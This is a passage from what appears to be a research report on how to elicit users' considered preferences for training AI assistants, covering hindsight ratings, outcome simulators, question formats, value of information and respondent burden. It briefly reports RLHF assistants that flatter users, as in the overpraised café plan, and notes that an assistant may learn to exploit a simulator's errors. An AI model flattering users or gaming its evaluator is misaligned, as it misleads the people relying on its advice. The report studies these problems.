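| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who released the assistant with the higher immediate rating would have chosen the worse one. The difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people in each group, so a careful developer would have called it a tie. The immediate ratings did not reflect a large difference in how well the advice served people. Among users of the RLHF assistant, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with utility.

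The researchers gave participants the missing fact, so the second rating took only a few seconds and is a good example of an informed preference, as defined earlier. It isn't an experienced preference, because nobody took a television home or spent their own money, and the researchers had chosen what each participant was supposed to want.

The experiment also doesn't show how people respond to uncertain simulated outcomes. Whether the television had 8K resolution was fixed in the imaginary shop, so participants had no reason to doubt what they were told. A user with a café who reads that her business will probably fail in its second year may not believe it, and her rating of the advice would then reflect her opinion of the simulator.

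### How far the results reach

All the training feedback came from a language model. To check whether it judged as people do, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten of their scenarios. In all ten, the model agreed with the majority about which of two shops served the customer better, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten out of ten is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Comparing the model with a majority also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed, which matters if the aim is to learn what a particular user would want on reflection.

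Every task in the paper had a right answer that the researchers could look up. They built the restaurant recommendation and course advice tasks in the same way as the shopping task, with three options and a list of features. Hindsight training raised utility on those tasks too. It also improved the shopping assistant's scores on general tests of truthfulness, although the assistant had trained only on shopping. Its score on one test of sycophancy, which measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, changed only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

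Suppose a user asks whether to tell an old friend that he drinks too much. The outcome depends on the friend, whom the simulator knows only from the user's description. He might be furious for a month and grateful after a year. The simulator could write a convincing story in which the friendship ends and another in which it deepens, and nobody could say which was more probable. Career choices are even harder to simulate because the user's values may change along the way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture events with many stages, and that people may value the same outcome differently.

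Liang and colleagues published the work in a volume of conference papers in July 2026, and no one else appears to have replicated it yet. They trained small models from 2023 and 2024 as assistants. Better models should make better simulators, but a stronger assistant may also be better at finding a simulator's mistakes.

### Broader and more realistic simulations

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates more complicated consequences. A language model reads a request and an answer, then builds a branching diagram of events that might follow over days, months and years. It estimates how likely and how serious each event is, describes how the event might affect groups such as small business owners, and revises the answer using those groups' simulated concerns. The researchers report an improvement of over 20% on 100 requests that seem harmless but could indirectly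 cause harm.

This approach can handle questions with no feature list to check. But it lacks the separation that Liang and colleagues' argument depends on, because the simulator reads the answer it is supposed to assess. If the assistant writes that the café's location is superb, the simulator may base its predictions on that claim.

The simulated people also need testing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used records of real conversations to train models that generate a user's private reactions and a rating for each reply. These simulators were more realistic than models only prompted to play a user, and produced better assistants. However, they rate each turn as it happens, so they may reproduce immediate ratings more faithfully without getting closer to the ratings users would give on reflection.

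A simulated user may also respond to information differently from a person. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students with a particular misconception responded in much the same way whether or not the feedback addressed it. A simulated café owner with the same fault might change her mind after any criticism, relevant or not, and would be useless for finding out which warning the real owner needed. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains user simulators for assistants to practise on, tested the resulting assistants with nine simulated users and did not check whether the gains carried over to people. The paper warns that simulators from different model families may share the same biases, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

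### Keeping the simulator accurate

An accurate simulator can become less accurate if developers train it on comparisons, as they do with assistants, by asking a judge which of two predicted outcomes was closer to what happened. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows this with a model that predicted what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube past an obstacle. Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on truthful comparisons, using the formula that turns preferences into scores in RLHF. Between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability moved to outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 variations they had simulated for each situation.

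The fault is that a comparison rewards an outcome for being closer to the truth than the alternative, even if that outcome never happens. Suppose that 60% of cafés on a street fail, 40% thrive and none breaks even. "Breaks even" is closer to the truth than "fails" when a café thrives, and closer than "thrives" when a café fails, so it wins many comparisons without ever being right. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the fitted model gives breaking even a probability of about 33% and thriving only about 25%. More comparisons won't fix this. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on the outcomes themselves, it misplaced at most 1.4 percentage points of probability. They studied only one model and one simulated robot task, but the arithmetic applies to other tasks too. A developer should therefore train a simulator on records of what happened, such as how long cafés at various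 rents stayed open.

For the café user, the developer should give the simulator her decision to sign the lease, the rent, her savings and independent figures for trade on the street, but not the assistant's praise or her own sales forecast. The developer should run the simulator many times and show the range of results, because a single vivid story of bankruptcy could distort the evaluator's judgment as much as real bad luck could.

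A few real outcomes can then correct the simulator. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this when a language model predicts the results of machine-learning experiments. One is to rescale the predictions to fit real results while keeping their order. This would correct a simulator that overestimates how well every café will do, but not one that wrongly ranks signing above waiting. The other is to run a few of the proposals the model rated most highly and add the results to the records the model reads, which can correct the ranking as well. An assistant's developer could similarly send delayed review prompts to a few users who followed the advice the simulator scored highest. If the assistant has learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, those users are the most likely to have been misled.

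## Choosing the form of the question

Once the café owner has seen a simulated outcome or her own accounts, the designer has to decide how she will give her judgment. She could give a number, choose between two answers, tick a reason, write a comment or talk it over with a chatbot. The quickest of these takes a few seconds and the slowest about a quarter of an hour, and a long conversation may change the preference the designer wanted to measure.

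### Five ways to ask about one answer

Here is each form as she might see it in April, with her January conversation on the screen.

| Form | Wording | What a reply reveals | Main cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | "How useful was this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)?" | Roughly how satisfied she is | A few seconds |
| Pairwise comparison | "Here are the answer you got and another one. Which would you rather have had that evening? You can also say that both were good or both were bad." | Which of the two she prefers | Reading both answers |
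| Ready-made reasons | "What should the assistant have done differently? Tick any that apply: asked about my figures / praised the plan less / encouraged me more / been shorter / nothing / something else" | Which of the listed changes she wants | Reading the list |
| Free comment | "What should the assistant have told you that evening?" | Whatever she notices and can put into words | Composing a reply, which may include private details |
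| Short guided dialogue | The free-comment question, then two or three about her reply, such as "Would you have wanted that at the start of the answer?" | Her reasons, and when she would want something else | Several minutes, and more private details |

A rating of 3 suggests that an answer lacked something but doesn't identify what. People also use scales differently. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, point out that people asked to set a robot's speed disagree about what "slow" means, which is one reason researchers turned to comparisons. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, warn that the numbers in a preference model may not match how users think about their preferences. Ratings are more useful when a developer compares the averages of two randomly assigned groups, or one person's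 ratings at two times, because habits with the scale then affect both sets of ratings.

A comparison doesn't need a rating scale, but the result depends on the alternative shown. The café owner may choose a sober answer over the warm one, even though she would have preferred a third that kept the friendly tone and opened with the rent. Comparisons also take time, since most people will need over three minutes to read two 400-word answers. The number of questions grows quickly too. Comparing every pair among *m* versions of an answer takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 questions, which is 6 for four versions and 45 for ten.

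Letting people tick ready-made reasons can be a good compromise. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, tested this in a recommender system for articles and pictures. They had 23 people explain their choices aloud, and turned reasons that came up at least twice into tick boxes, such as "budget smarter" under a heading about current goals. Then 518 other people each filled in one of four questionnaires and bookmarked what interested them. The researchers trained models to predict the bookmarks from the answers.

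Ticking reasons took a median of 38 seconds and gave the best predictions, with a score of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rating twelve sample items took 55 seconds and scored 0.30. Choosing topics from a list also scored 0.30 but took 16 seconds. Participants thought that topics and ratings revealed more about their interests than reasons did, so a designer shouldn't rely on users' opinions of which form conveys their preferences best.

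Schnabel and colleagues left emotional reasons out of their tick boxes, although these appeared in over half of the explanations people gave aloud. They doubted that such reasons would help predict other choices, and found some of what people said hard to turn into options. The café owner may have liked the warm answer mainly because it made her feel that someone believed in her. A list that covers only facts, length and tone would miss this, so she might tick "nothing" or an option that seems close enough. Designers can reduce this problem by first collecting free comments from a small group, basing the options on those, and keeping a "something else" box.

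### A test with people whom questions tire quickly

Shankar and colleagues compared three forms with 10 adults who had partial or complete paralysis and limited use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, and gave their preferences on how fast it should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. Everyone used all three forms, in varying order.

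The questionnaire, in which participants picked a level for each setting in seven situations, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words. The researchers stopped the pairwise comparisons after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41 of the 153 pairs. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

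Participants then rated each form on the NASA-TLX. Free comments scored better than comparisons on all six scales. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and performance, despite taking two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, but the researchers traced this to one participant who had just done the comparisons and was exhausted. Without that participant, comments scored better on those scales too. Because one participant in ten could reverse these results, it is safest to treat comments and questionnaires as about equally burdensome.

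Comparisons did badly partly because the researchers asked about every pair. A developer who wants the café owner's view of two answers needs only one comparison. Shankar and colleagues argue that even software that asks only about the most informative pairs would demand too much of people with severe impairments, but they did not test any such software.

The study doesn't show whether the less tiring form lost accuracy. Nobody finished the comparisons, so the researchers had no complete model from them to compare with, and they didn't test how the robot behaved under comments against how it behaved under the questionnaire. A language model inferred 42 preferences from participants' comments, and two experts confirmed that the robot's rules reflected all of them. Participants mostly thought the resulting settings were appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged that the settings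 matched what participants had asked for. Free comments therefore produced usable rules, but the questionnaire might have done as well in two-thirds of the time.

### Letting a language model ask

Guided dialogues used to need a human interviewer or a fixed script. Language models can now write each question in response to the last reply. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes an early method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a model questions a user and then predicts her decisions from her replies. The model may ask open questions or yes/no questions, or make up examples for her to judge.

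The user could instead write what she wants in a prompt. GATE predicted people's decisions better than their own prompts did in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the score accounted for time. Yes/no questions did better in every setting, although there were too few data to establish this for moral questions. Users generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. This suggests that a conversation need not be more tiring than a free comment. The café owner may find it easier to answer "Should it have asked where your sales forecast came from?" than to fill an empty comment box.

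*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google Research system that combines several forms of question on one screen. At each turn, a chatbot offers three candidate replies, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. To praise or criticise a reply, she picks one of three model-generated reasons or writes her own. The software turns her feedback into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. If the café user picked "praises the plan without checking the figures", the principle might be "Check a plan's figures before praising it."

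Later researchers paid more attention to users who had not yet worked out what they wanted. They had language models ask these users to explain and reconsider their judgments, then used the replies to model each user's preferences.

### A reward model built from one person's reflections

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a method called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). It gives each person their own reward model, whereas standard RLHF fits one model to many people's judgments, which can drown out unusual preferences. In the paper's main example, the user decides whether a computer-controlled farmer behaves respectfully as it moves around a small grid, picking apples in its own orchard and sometimes in its neighbours'.

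1. The user names a value, such as respect.
2. The software sorts recordings of the farmer's behaviour into groups of similar ones and picks the recording closest to the centre of each group. A handful of examples then covers a wide range of behaviour.
3. The user says whether the farmer acted respectfully in each example, and explains why in one to three sentences.
4. A language model guesses which features she is going by, such as whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picks up rubbish. She says which of them matter. If she has changed her mind, she can judge the first examples again.
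5. The language model estimates how likely she is to call each recording in a second set respectful. The software asks her about the one it is least sure of, adds her explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until its uncertainty falls below a set limit.
6. The language model, with the whole conversation in its prompt, then labels new behaviour as respectful (1) or not (0). This is her personal reward model.

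The uncertainty in the fifth step is

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model gives the two labels for a recording probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, *U* is 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, *U* is 0.9, and the software asks about that recording first.

For the café user, the value might be honesty about her plans, and the examples might be replies to business plans that range from gushing to blunt. The language model might guess that she objects to praise without evidence but not to a friendly tone. It might then ask her about a reply it can't classify, such as one that mentions the rent only in the last line. Nobody has yet tested IRDA in this way, and Blair and colleagues list aligning language models as future work.

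The researchers ran two studies, limiting each participant to one round of reconsidering and one round of uncertain examples. In the first, 21 people defined respect for the farmer. In the second, 9 people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test how well each model predicted the person's labels. Random guessing would score about 50%.

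| | Respectful farmer | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |

Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second study had only nine people and its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. Part of the gain may come from the test's design, because participants labelled the test cases straight after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed what someone meant by respect, the model without the dialogue had to predict her new judgments from explanations she gave before her definition changed. That model also had less of her writing to learn from. The studies therefore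 show that IRDA helps predict what people say just after a reflective conversation, but not whether they would say the same a month later.

At participants' average pace, labelling 30 cases took about eight minutes in the farmer study and seven in the car study. In the car study, neural networks trained on those labels predicted people's judgments much better than an 18-minute dialogue did. In the farmer study, a 16-minute dialogue did better than the networks. Participants might have labelled more slowly without the dialogue as practice, but probably not by enough to change the comparison.

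Participants agreed more in the car study than in the farmer study. Most wanted to minimise deaths and took account of traffic law, so a model trained on everyone's labels did well. The network also received each case as a list of 26 numbers, which made the patterns easier to learn. When it received pictures instead, the personal version scored only 67%. In the farmer study, participants relied on 12 different features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A long dialogue is more likely to be worth the time when people mean different things by the same word. "Supportive" may well be such a word, whereas a few labels are enough to learn that someone prefers shorter answers.

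### When questions make people leave

Blair and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study with an interview, but ordinary users can close the window. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, measured how many people do so when a chatbot makes them stop and think. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (BIT, 2025) reports on an online trial that randomly assigned adults in Britain and the United States to four groups and gave them decisions designed to trigger common biases. One group had no chatbot, one could use it if they wished, and the other two had to send it at least one message before answering each question. In one of these last two, the reflective group, BIT had instructed the chatbot to ask questions instead of giving solutions, for example "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

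| Group | Started | Finished | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,301 | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| Optional chatbot | 1,285 | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Required chatbot that gave answers | 1,301 | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Required chatbot that asked reflective questions | 1,221 | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

Over a third of the reflective group left, but most of them probably did so for reasons unrelated to reflection, since nearly as many left the group whose chatbot gave answers. Both chatbots required an extra message for each question and took up to ten seconds to reply. The reflective questions themselves seem to account for the five-percentage-point difference between the groups, which chance alone would rarely produce at this sample size. In practice, a designer can't fully separate the two causes, because any guided dialogue involves extra messages and some waiting.

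People who finished were younger on average than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. The finishers in all four groups looked similar in age, education and other recorded traits. They could still have differed in patience or how carefully they made decisions, which BIT had not measured. BIT therefore calculated how small or large each effect would have been if the people who left had been extreme cases. Under the worst assumptions, some effects shrank substantially or reversed.

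The trial's best result for reflection came from some participants who judged two versions of a moral dilemma. In one of the two orders, the reflective group answered more consistently than people without a chatbot. The questions may have led people to notice how similar the two versions were, but people who answer inconsistently may also have been more likely to leave the trial. The chatbot that gave answers cut outcome bias by about two-thirds, while reflective questions did not significantly reduce it. A few open questions may therefore not stop the café owner from judging the January advice by her luck since then.

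The results can be badly distorted if people who prefer one answer give up more often than those who prefer the other. Suppose 100 café owners start a reflective dialogue about the warm answer and a sober one. Sixty prefer the sober answer, 40 prefer the warm one, and nobody changes their mind. If 10 of those who prefer the sober answer and 25 of those who prefer the warm one give up, 50 of the 65 who finish prefer the sober answer, which is 77%. A developer who had found 60% with a one-click question would wrongly conclude that reflection had changed people's minds.

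The simplest protection is to ask for a one-click choice first, save it, and then offer the dialogue. The developer keeps the first choice of everyone who leaves the dialogue and can check whether their choices differed from those of users who stayed. This order also follows the earlier advice to collect a verdict before an explanation.

### Faults in the wording

A leading question suggests its own answer. Asking the café owner "Did it bother you that the assistant failed to check your rent?" implies that the assistant failed. To get an informed preference, the designer has to include facts in the question, but can let the owner judge the answers herself: "Rent turned out to be a quarter of sales, but your plan assumed a tenth. Which of these answers would you rather have had?" The designer should also include any fact that favours the warm answer, such as a neighbouring café that pays the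 same rent and does well.

Even neutrally worded questions can steer people by what they ask about. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people who were making a major decision, such as whether to start a business. Participants wrote down their thoughts alone and then discussed them with one of two chatbots. The researchers told both chatbots to keep their follow-up questions neutral, ask one thing at a time and introduce no new viewpoints. One chatbot also tracked whether each person had written about feelings and values, outside circumstances or past experience, and asked about whatever they had left out. People who talked to the other chatbot used more analytical and less emotional language. These word counts show that harmless questions can push a conversation in one direction, though they don't show how anyone was thinking. If a chatbot asks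 the café owner three times about her figures, she will probably conclude that the answer's main fault was its figures.

Tarvirdians and colleagues also found that 10 participants were frustrated that the chatbot asked questions but gave no advice. A designer can reduce this frustration by stating the purpose at the start, for example, "We'd like three minutes of your views on the January answer. This won't give you new advice about the café."

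IRDA's fourth step carries a more obvious risk of leading people, because the language model suggests features that the user hasn't mentioned. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that several participants revised their definition of respect after reading these suggestions. The researchers count this as a benefit, since a few examples can't contain every behaviour a person cares about, and some participants had not considered the suggested ones. But people may accept a suggestion because it sounds reasonable. The designer can save the user's definition before showing her any suggestions, then ask her to judge new examples a few weeks later. If she still applies the feature she added, she has probably adopted it as her own.

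Flattering options are a separate fault. If the choices are "Be honest with me" and "Tell me what I want to hear", almost everyone will pick honesty, because the other option makes the person who chooses it look weak. The designer learns how people like to see themselves. A better question describes two replies and includes the drawback of each:

- "Start with the weakest figure in my plan, even if I find that discouraging."
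- "Start with what is good about my plan, even if I may stop reading before the problems."

The options can also flatter the user when a language model writes them, as in ConstitutionMaker. An assistant that overpraised the café plan might offer "It recognised how carefully I had budgeted" as a reason for liking its answer, and the user would be praising herself by ticking it.

Questions about general rules give misleading answers when the preference depends on the situation. Some of Blair and colleagues' participants thought it respectful for the farmer to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had entered the farmer's first, so "Should it stay out of other orchards?" has no single right answer for them. Shankar and colleagues describe a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because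 it may startle her. A designer who asked her about speed and sound separately and combined the answers would give her the robot she dislikes.

Their software handles this by recording a default, any exceptions and the reason for each. In one example, the robot by default keeps a medium distance from a user who had had a stroke, but it stays further away when it approaches her side, because she was uncomfortable with it in her personal space. A standing rule for the café owner could take the same form: "Look for faults in my plans before you encourage me. Once I have signed something I can't undo, help me make it work. Criticism is only useful to me while I can still change the plan." To arrive at this rule, the designer could show her a reply to a real plan, ask what she would change, and then ask, "When would you want the opposite?"

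### Which form suits which preference

The table applies these findings to the four targets described earlier. Each row starts with the least burdensome form likely to work, followed by a form for users willing to do more.

| Target | Start with | Add if the user is willing | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preference | One pairwise comparison, with the facts next to both answers | A free comment on which fact mattered | A single rating, because it doesn't show what she would have preferred |
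| Experienced preference | Ready-made reasons, written from other users' comments | A free comment, or a guided dialogue after a serious decision | A long series of comparisons, because she acted on only one answer |
| Stable preference | The same comparison some weeks apart | The same choice in another format, such as two separate ratings | A guided dialogue between the two measurements, because it may change her preference |
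| Standing rule | A choice between two described replies, each with its drawback | A short guided dialogue about a real case and its exceptions | "Do you want honest answers?", because almost everyone will say yes |

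## Deciding how often and how much to ask

Even the quickest question wastes a user's time if her reply doesn't change what the assistant does. Before asking, a designer can estimate how much a reply would reveal and how much better the assistant would then serve her. The decision to ask should depend on the second estimate, because a reply can reveal a lot about a user without helping the assistant serve her better.

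### How much a reply reveals

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about a user's preference once she has answered a question. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each thing she might prefer, and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely preferences give 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain preference gives 0. Then

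information gain = H before the reply − average H after it

where the average weights each possible reply by its probability.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the café user wants blunt criticism of her plans and a 30% chance that she wants gentle criticism. That is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that her answers to a quick question about this are right 90% of the time, since she may misread it or describe the person she would like to be. She will say "blunt" with probability 0.66 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and if she does, the assistant can be 95% sure that she wants blunt criticism. If she says "gentle", it can be 79% sure that she wants gentle criticism. On average, her reply removes about 0.46 bits, roughly half the uncertainty.

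A developer with many answers to rank can use information gain to choose which pairs to show people. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated this in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, using 100 items whose true values they had set. Their best method favoured pairs whose results were hardest to predict, because a predictable result is uninformative. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method, which pairs items at random, needed more than 17,500 to do better.

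A developer who copies this rule has to avoid pairs of nearly identical answers, like some that ChatGPT has shown its users. The user's choice between them is unpredictable, but it would be just as unpredictable if the developer already knew her taste, so the information gain is zero.

### Whether the reply would change anything

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate either whether he would relocate or whether he prefers coffee to tea. Both questions can yield one bit of information, but only the first is likely to help the recruiter fill the job.

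The value of information measures this difference. It is the expected improvement in later decisions that an answer makes possible, an idea that Ronald Howard set out in 1966. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula that amounts to this:

V = average, over possible replies, of the best expected result given the reply − best expected result without asking

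In the café example, a suitable answer counts as 1 and an unsuitable one as 0. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to criticise bluntly, which suits the user with probability 0.70. If it asks and does what she says, its criticism suits her whenever her reply is right, which has probability 0.90. *V* is therefore 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for each conversation about a plan.

Now suppose the assistant is already 95% sure that she wants blunt criticism. Asking still yields about 0.12 bits of information. But if she says "gentle", the chance that she wants blunt criticism only falls to 68%, because few users like her want gentleness and her reply is more likely to be a mistake. The assistant should criticise her plan bluntly whatever she says, so the question has no value.

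This result depends on both kinds of mistake being equally bad. Suppose instead that blunt criticism makes a user who wanted gentleness close the chat, and that this does five times as much harm as giving gentle criticism to a user who wanted bluntness. Then even if the assistant is 95% sure that a user wants bluntness, a reply of "gentle" justifies changing its tone. Asking reduces the expected harm by 0.13 per conversation, where the milder mistake counts as 1.

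Two questions can also be useful when one alone is not. If the café user says "gentle" twice, and her errors are independent, the assistant should believe her. Asking a second time only when the first reply is "gentle" raises the chance of suitable criticism from 95% to 98% and takes an average of 1.14 questions. However, someone who misunderstands a question once may well misunderstand it again, so the second question needs different wording.

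To calculate *V*, the designer has to know which decision the reply will inform. De Lima and Yang point out that an open-ended interview may not be tied to any particular decision. The same is true of a free-form comment, whose most useful content may be a complaint the designer never thought of. A sensible approach is to collect a limited number of comments without calculating their value, and use them to find out which decisions are worth asking about.

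### Counting later conversations

A reply can improve many conversations, while the user bears the burden of answering only once. The rule is therefore to ask when

N × V > C

where *N* is the number of future conversations in which the reply will be useful and *C* is the burden, in the same units as *V*. If the question is as costly to the café user as one unsuitable answer, *C* is 1. With *V* at 0.20, it pays for itself after five conversations. A designer can estimate *C* in a pilot study by giving volunteers a choice between answering the question and putting up with an unsuitable answer.

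*N* should count only the conversations for which her reply stays true. If she has a 20% chance of changing her mind between one conversation and the next, the reply will hold for five conversations on average, even if she uses the assistant for the rest of her life. The benefit of asking would then only just match the burden on her.

In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to assistants that book travel, shop and arrange meetings for the same person over months. They subtract the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something private from the expected gain over future tasks. In their example, knowing a traveller's seat preference improves each booking by 0.05, and the burden of being asked is 0.15. Software that counts only the current booking's gain will never ask, because the burden exceeds that gain by 0.10. Over four bookings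 the gain is 0.20, so asking once leaves the traveller 0.05 better off.

They tested the rule in October 2026 on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes. The assistant initially knew only about half of these. It carried out ten tasks for each user and scored up to 1 on each task. Net utility is the total score minus assumed penalties for asking and disclosure.

| What the assistant asked about | Questions per user | Total score | Net utility |
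|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Everything it could | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model ranked as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Preferences worth the cost for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Preferences worth the cost over future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| The best choices, given the user's answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

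Asking everything produced nearly the best scores but, once the burden of answering was subtracted, left users worse off than asking nothing. Letting a language model choose the questions also left users worse off than asking nothing, partly because it asked about personal details that never affected a task, such as a favourite colour. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for asking from their method, it asked 1.79 times as many questions. The extra questions revealed useful preferences and raised scores by 0.07, but the added burden outweighed this gain, and net utility fell by 0.257.

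The advantage of counting future tasks is less certain. The difference between counting them and considering only the current task was 0.09, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because the answer could be reused, the difference over 20 tasks was 0.26, which was significant. The method also asked too much. It learned 80% of those preferences, while the ideal policy in the last row, which had access to the answers and the future tasks, learned only 45%.

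Designers may be able to apply the rule without predicting which kinds of task each user will bring, since such predictions did no better than assuming that all kinds were equally likely. Wang and colleagues warn, though, that their regular mix of tasks may explain this. The ideal policy also never asked about a reuse-dependent preference before the first task that needed it, which gives designers little reason to give new users a long questionnaire. This doesn't show that early questions do harm, because Wang and colleagues had set the policy to wait whenever waiting had no disadvantage.

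### Knowing when to stop

Wang and colleagues' software recalculates the value of the remaining questions after each reply, because one reply can make another question redundant. For example, a question about legroom may be less useful for a user who always travels in first class. The software stops when no remaining question is worth asking or when it has reached its limit for that conversation.

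M R and colleagues, also in October 2026, let a language model decide when to stop asking questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a small model question a simulated user before writing a new description for an image generator. They trained the model to recover as many missing details as possible. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%.

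When the trained models could stop early or ask up to twice as many questions, they asked 0.45 to 4.78 fewer on average, depending on the model and the simulated user. The share of details they recovered fell by 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points. This is partly because training had always fixed the number of questions and rewarded only the details recovered, so the models had no practice at deciding when to stop.

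Recovering less isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In one of the four comparisons, a model asked roughly 2.3 fewer questions and recovered 8.2 points less, or about 3.6 points for each question avoided. Whether a user would accept that trade depends on how much she minds answering, which the researchers did not include in the reward.

### What simulated users cannot show

In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance how burdensome a question was. Wang and colleagues gave each question a fixed penalty. Before any questions were asked, M R and colleagues' simulation randomly set how many each impatient user would answer. Simulations like these can show what follows from a penalty of 0.15, but not whether that penalty matches the burden on real users. Simulated users of this kind won't resent a badly timed question or click at random to get rid of it.

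Such assumptions can be far from real behaviour, as a later study of 76 people by M R and colleagues shows. Participants looked at a photograph, described it to the assistant, and answered its questions for as long as they liked, up to 15 per round. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, they also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the images matched the photographs better.

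The simulations had not predicted this. In them, when free to stop, the trained models asked more questions than the untrained model did, not fewer. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough, which would mean their patience depends on the questions. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage, even when the model was tested with impatient simulated users, though it should have taught the model to ask the most valuable questions first.

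The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer, and the dialogue in a round grew from 195 words to 267 on average. The researchers did not measure mental effort, so the time saved is the best evidence that the burden fell. The participants were paid $12 an hour and could keep looking at the photograph they were describing. A café owner who has to work out what she wants between customers, without pay, may give up sooner.

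### How people respond to repeated questions

Experience sampling provides better evidence on burden, because its researchers have spent years interrupting people with questionnaires and asking how they felt about the interruptions. *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length on Perceived Burden* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 163 students to answer a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day. Longer questionnaires increased the burden and reduced the quantity and quality of the data, but more frequent ones did not. This suggests that designers should shorten requests before making them less frequent.

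Later results complicate that advice. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* found that people who received more prompts a day reported a higher burden, averaging 2.56 compared with 2.01, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They still answered 68% of their prompts, compared with 71% for people who received fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment compared questionnaires of 33 and 82 items. *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*, a thesis based on this work, reports that the longer questionnaire did not feel more burdensome, but that answers to it varied less from one occasion to the next, possibly because people were answering more mechanically.

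In *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Eisele and colleagues' students, using the time spent on each screen to identify careless answers. More frequent questionnaires led to more carelessness and made it grow faster from day to day, but longer questionnaires did not lead to more carelessness. Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that people may reduce the burden by skipping long questionnaires and rushing through frequent ones. But the thesis found no increase in careless answers with more frequent prompts, so the effect of frequency remains uncertain.

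These studies disagree about which kind of request feels more burdensome, but none of them supports judging burden by the response rate alone. People can keep replying while paying less attention. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small interview study in which participants coped with months of prompts by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral over time. This can especially distort comparisons between early and late ratings. If the café owner rated the January answer 5 and rates it 3 in June, she may have changed her mind or grown tired of being asked.

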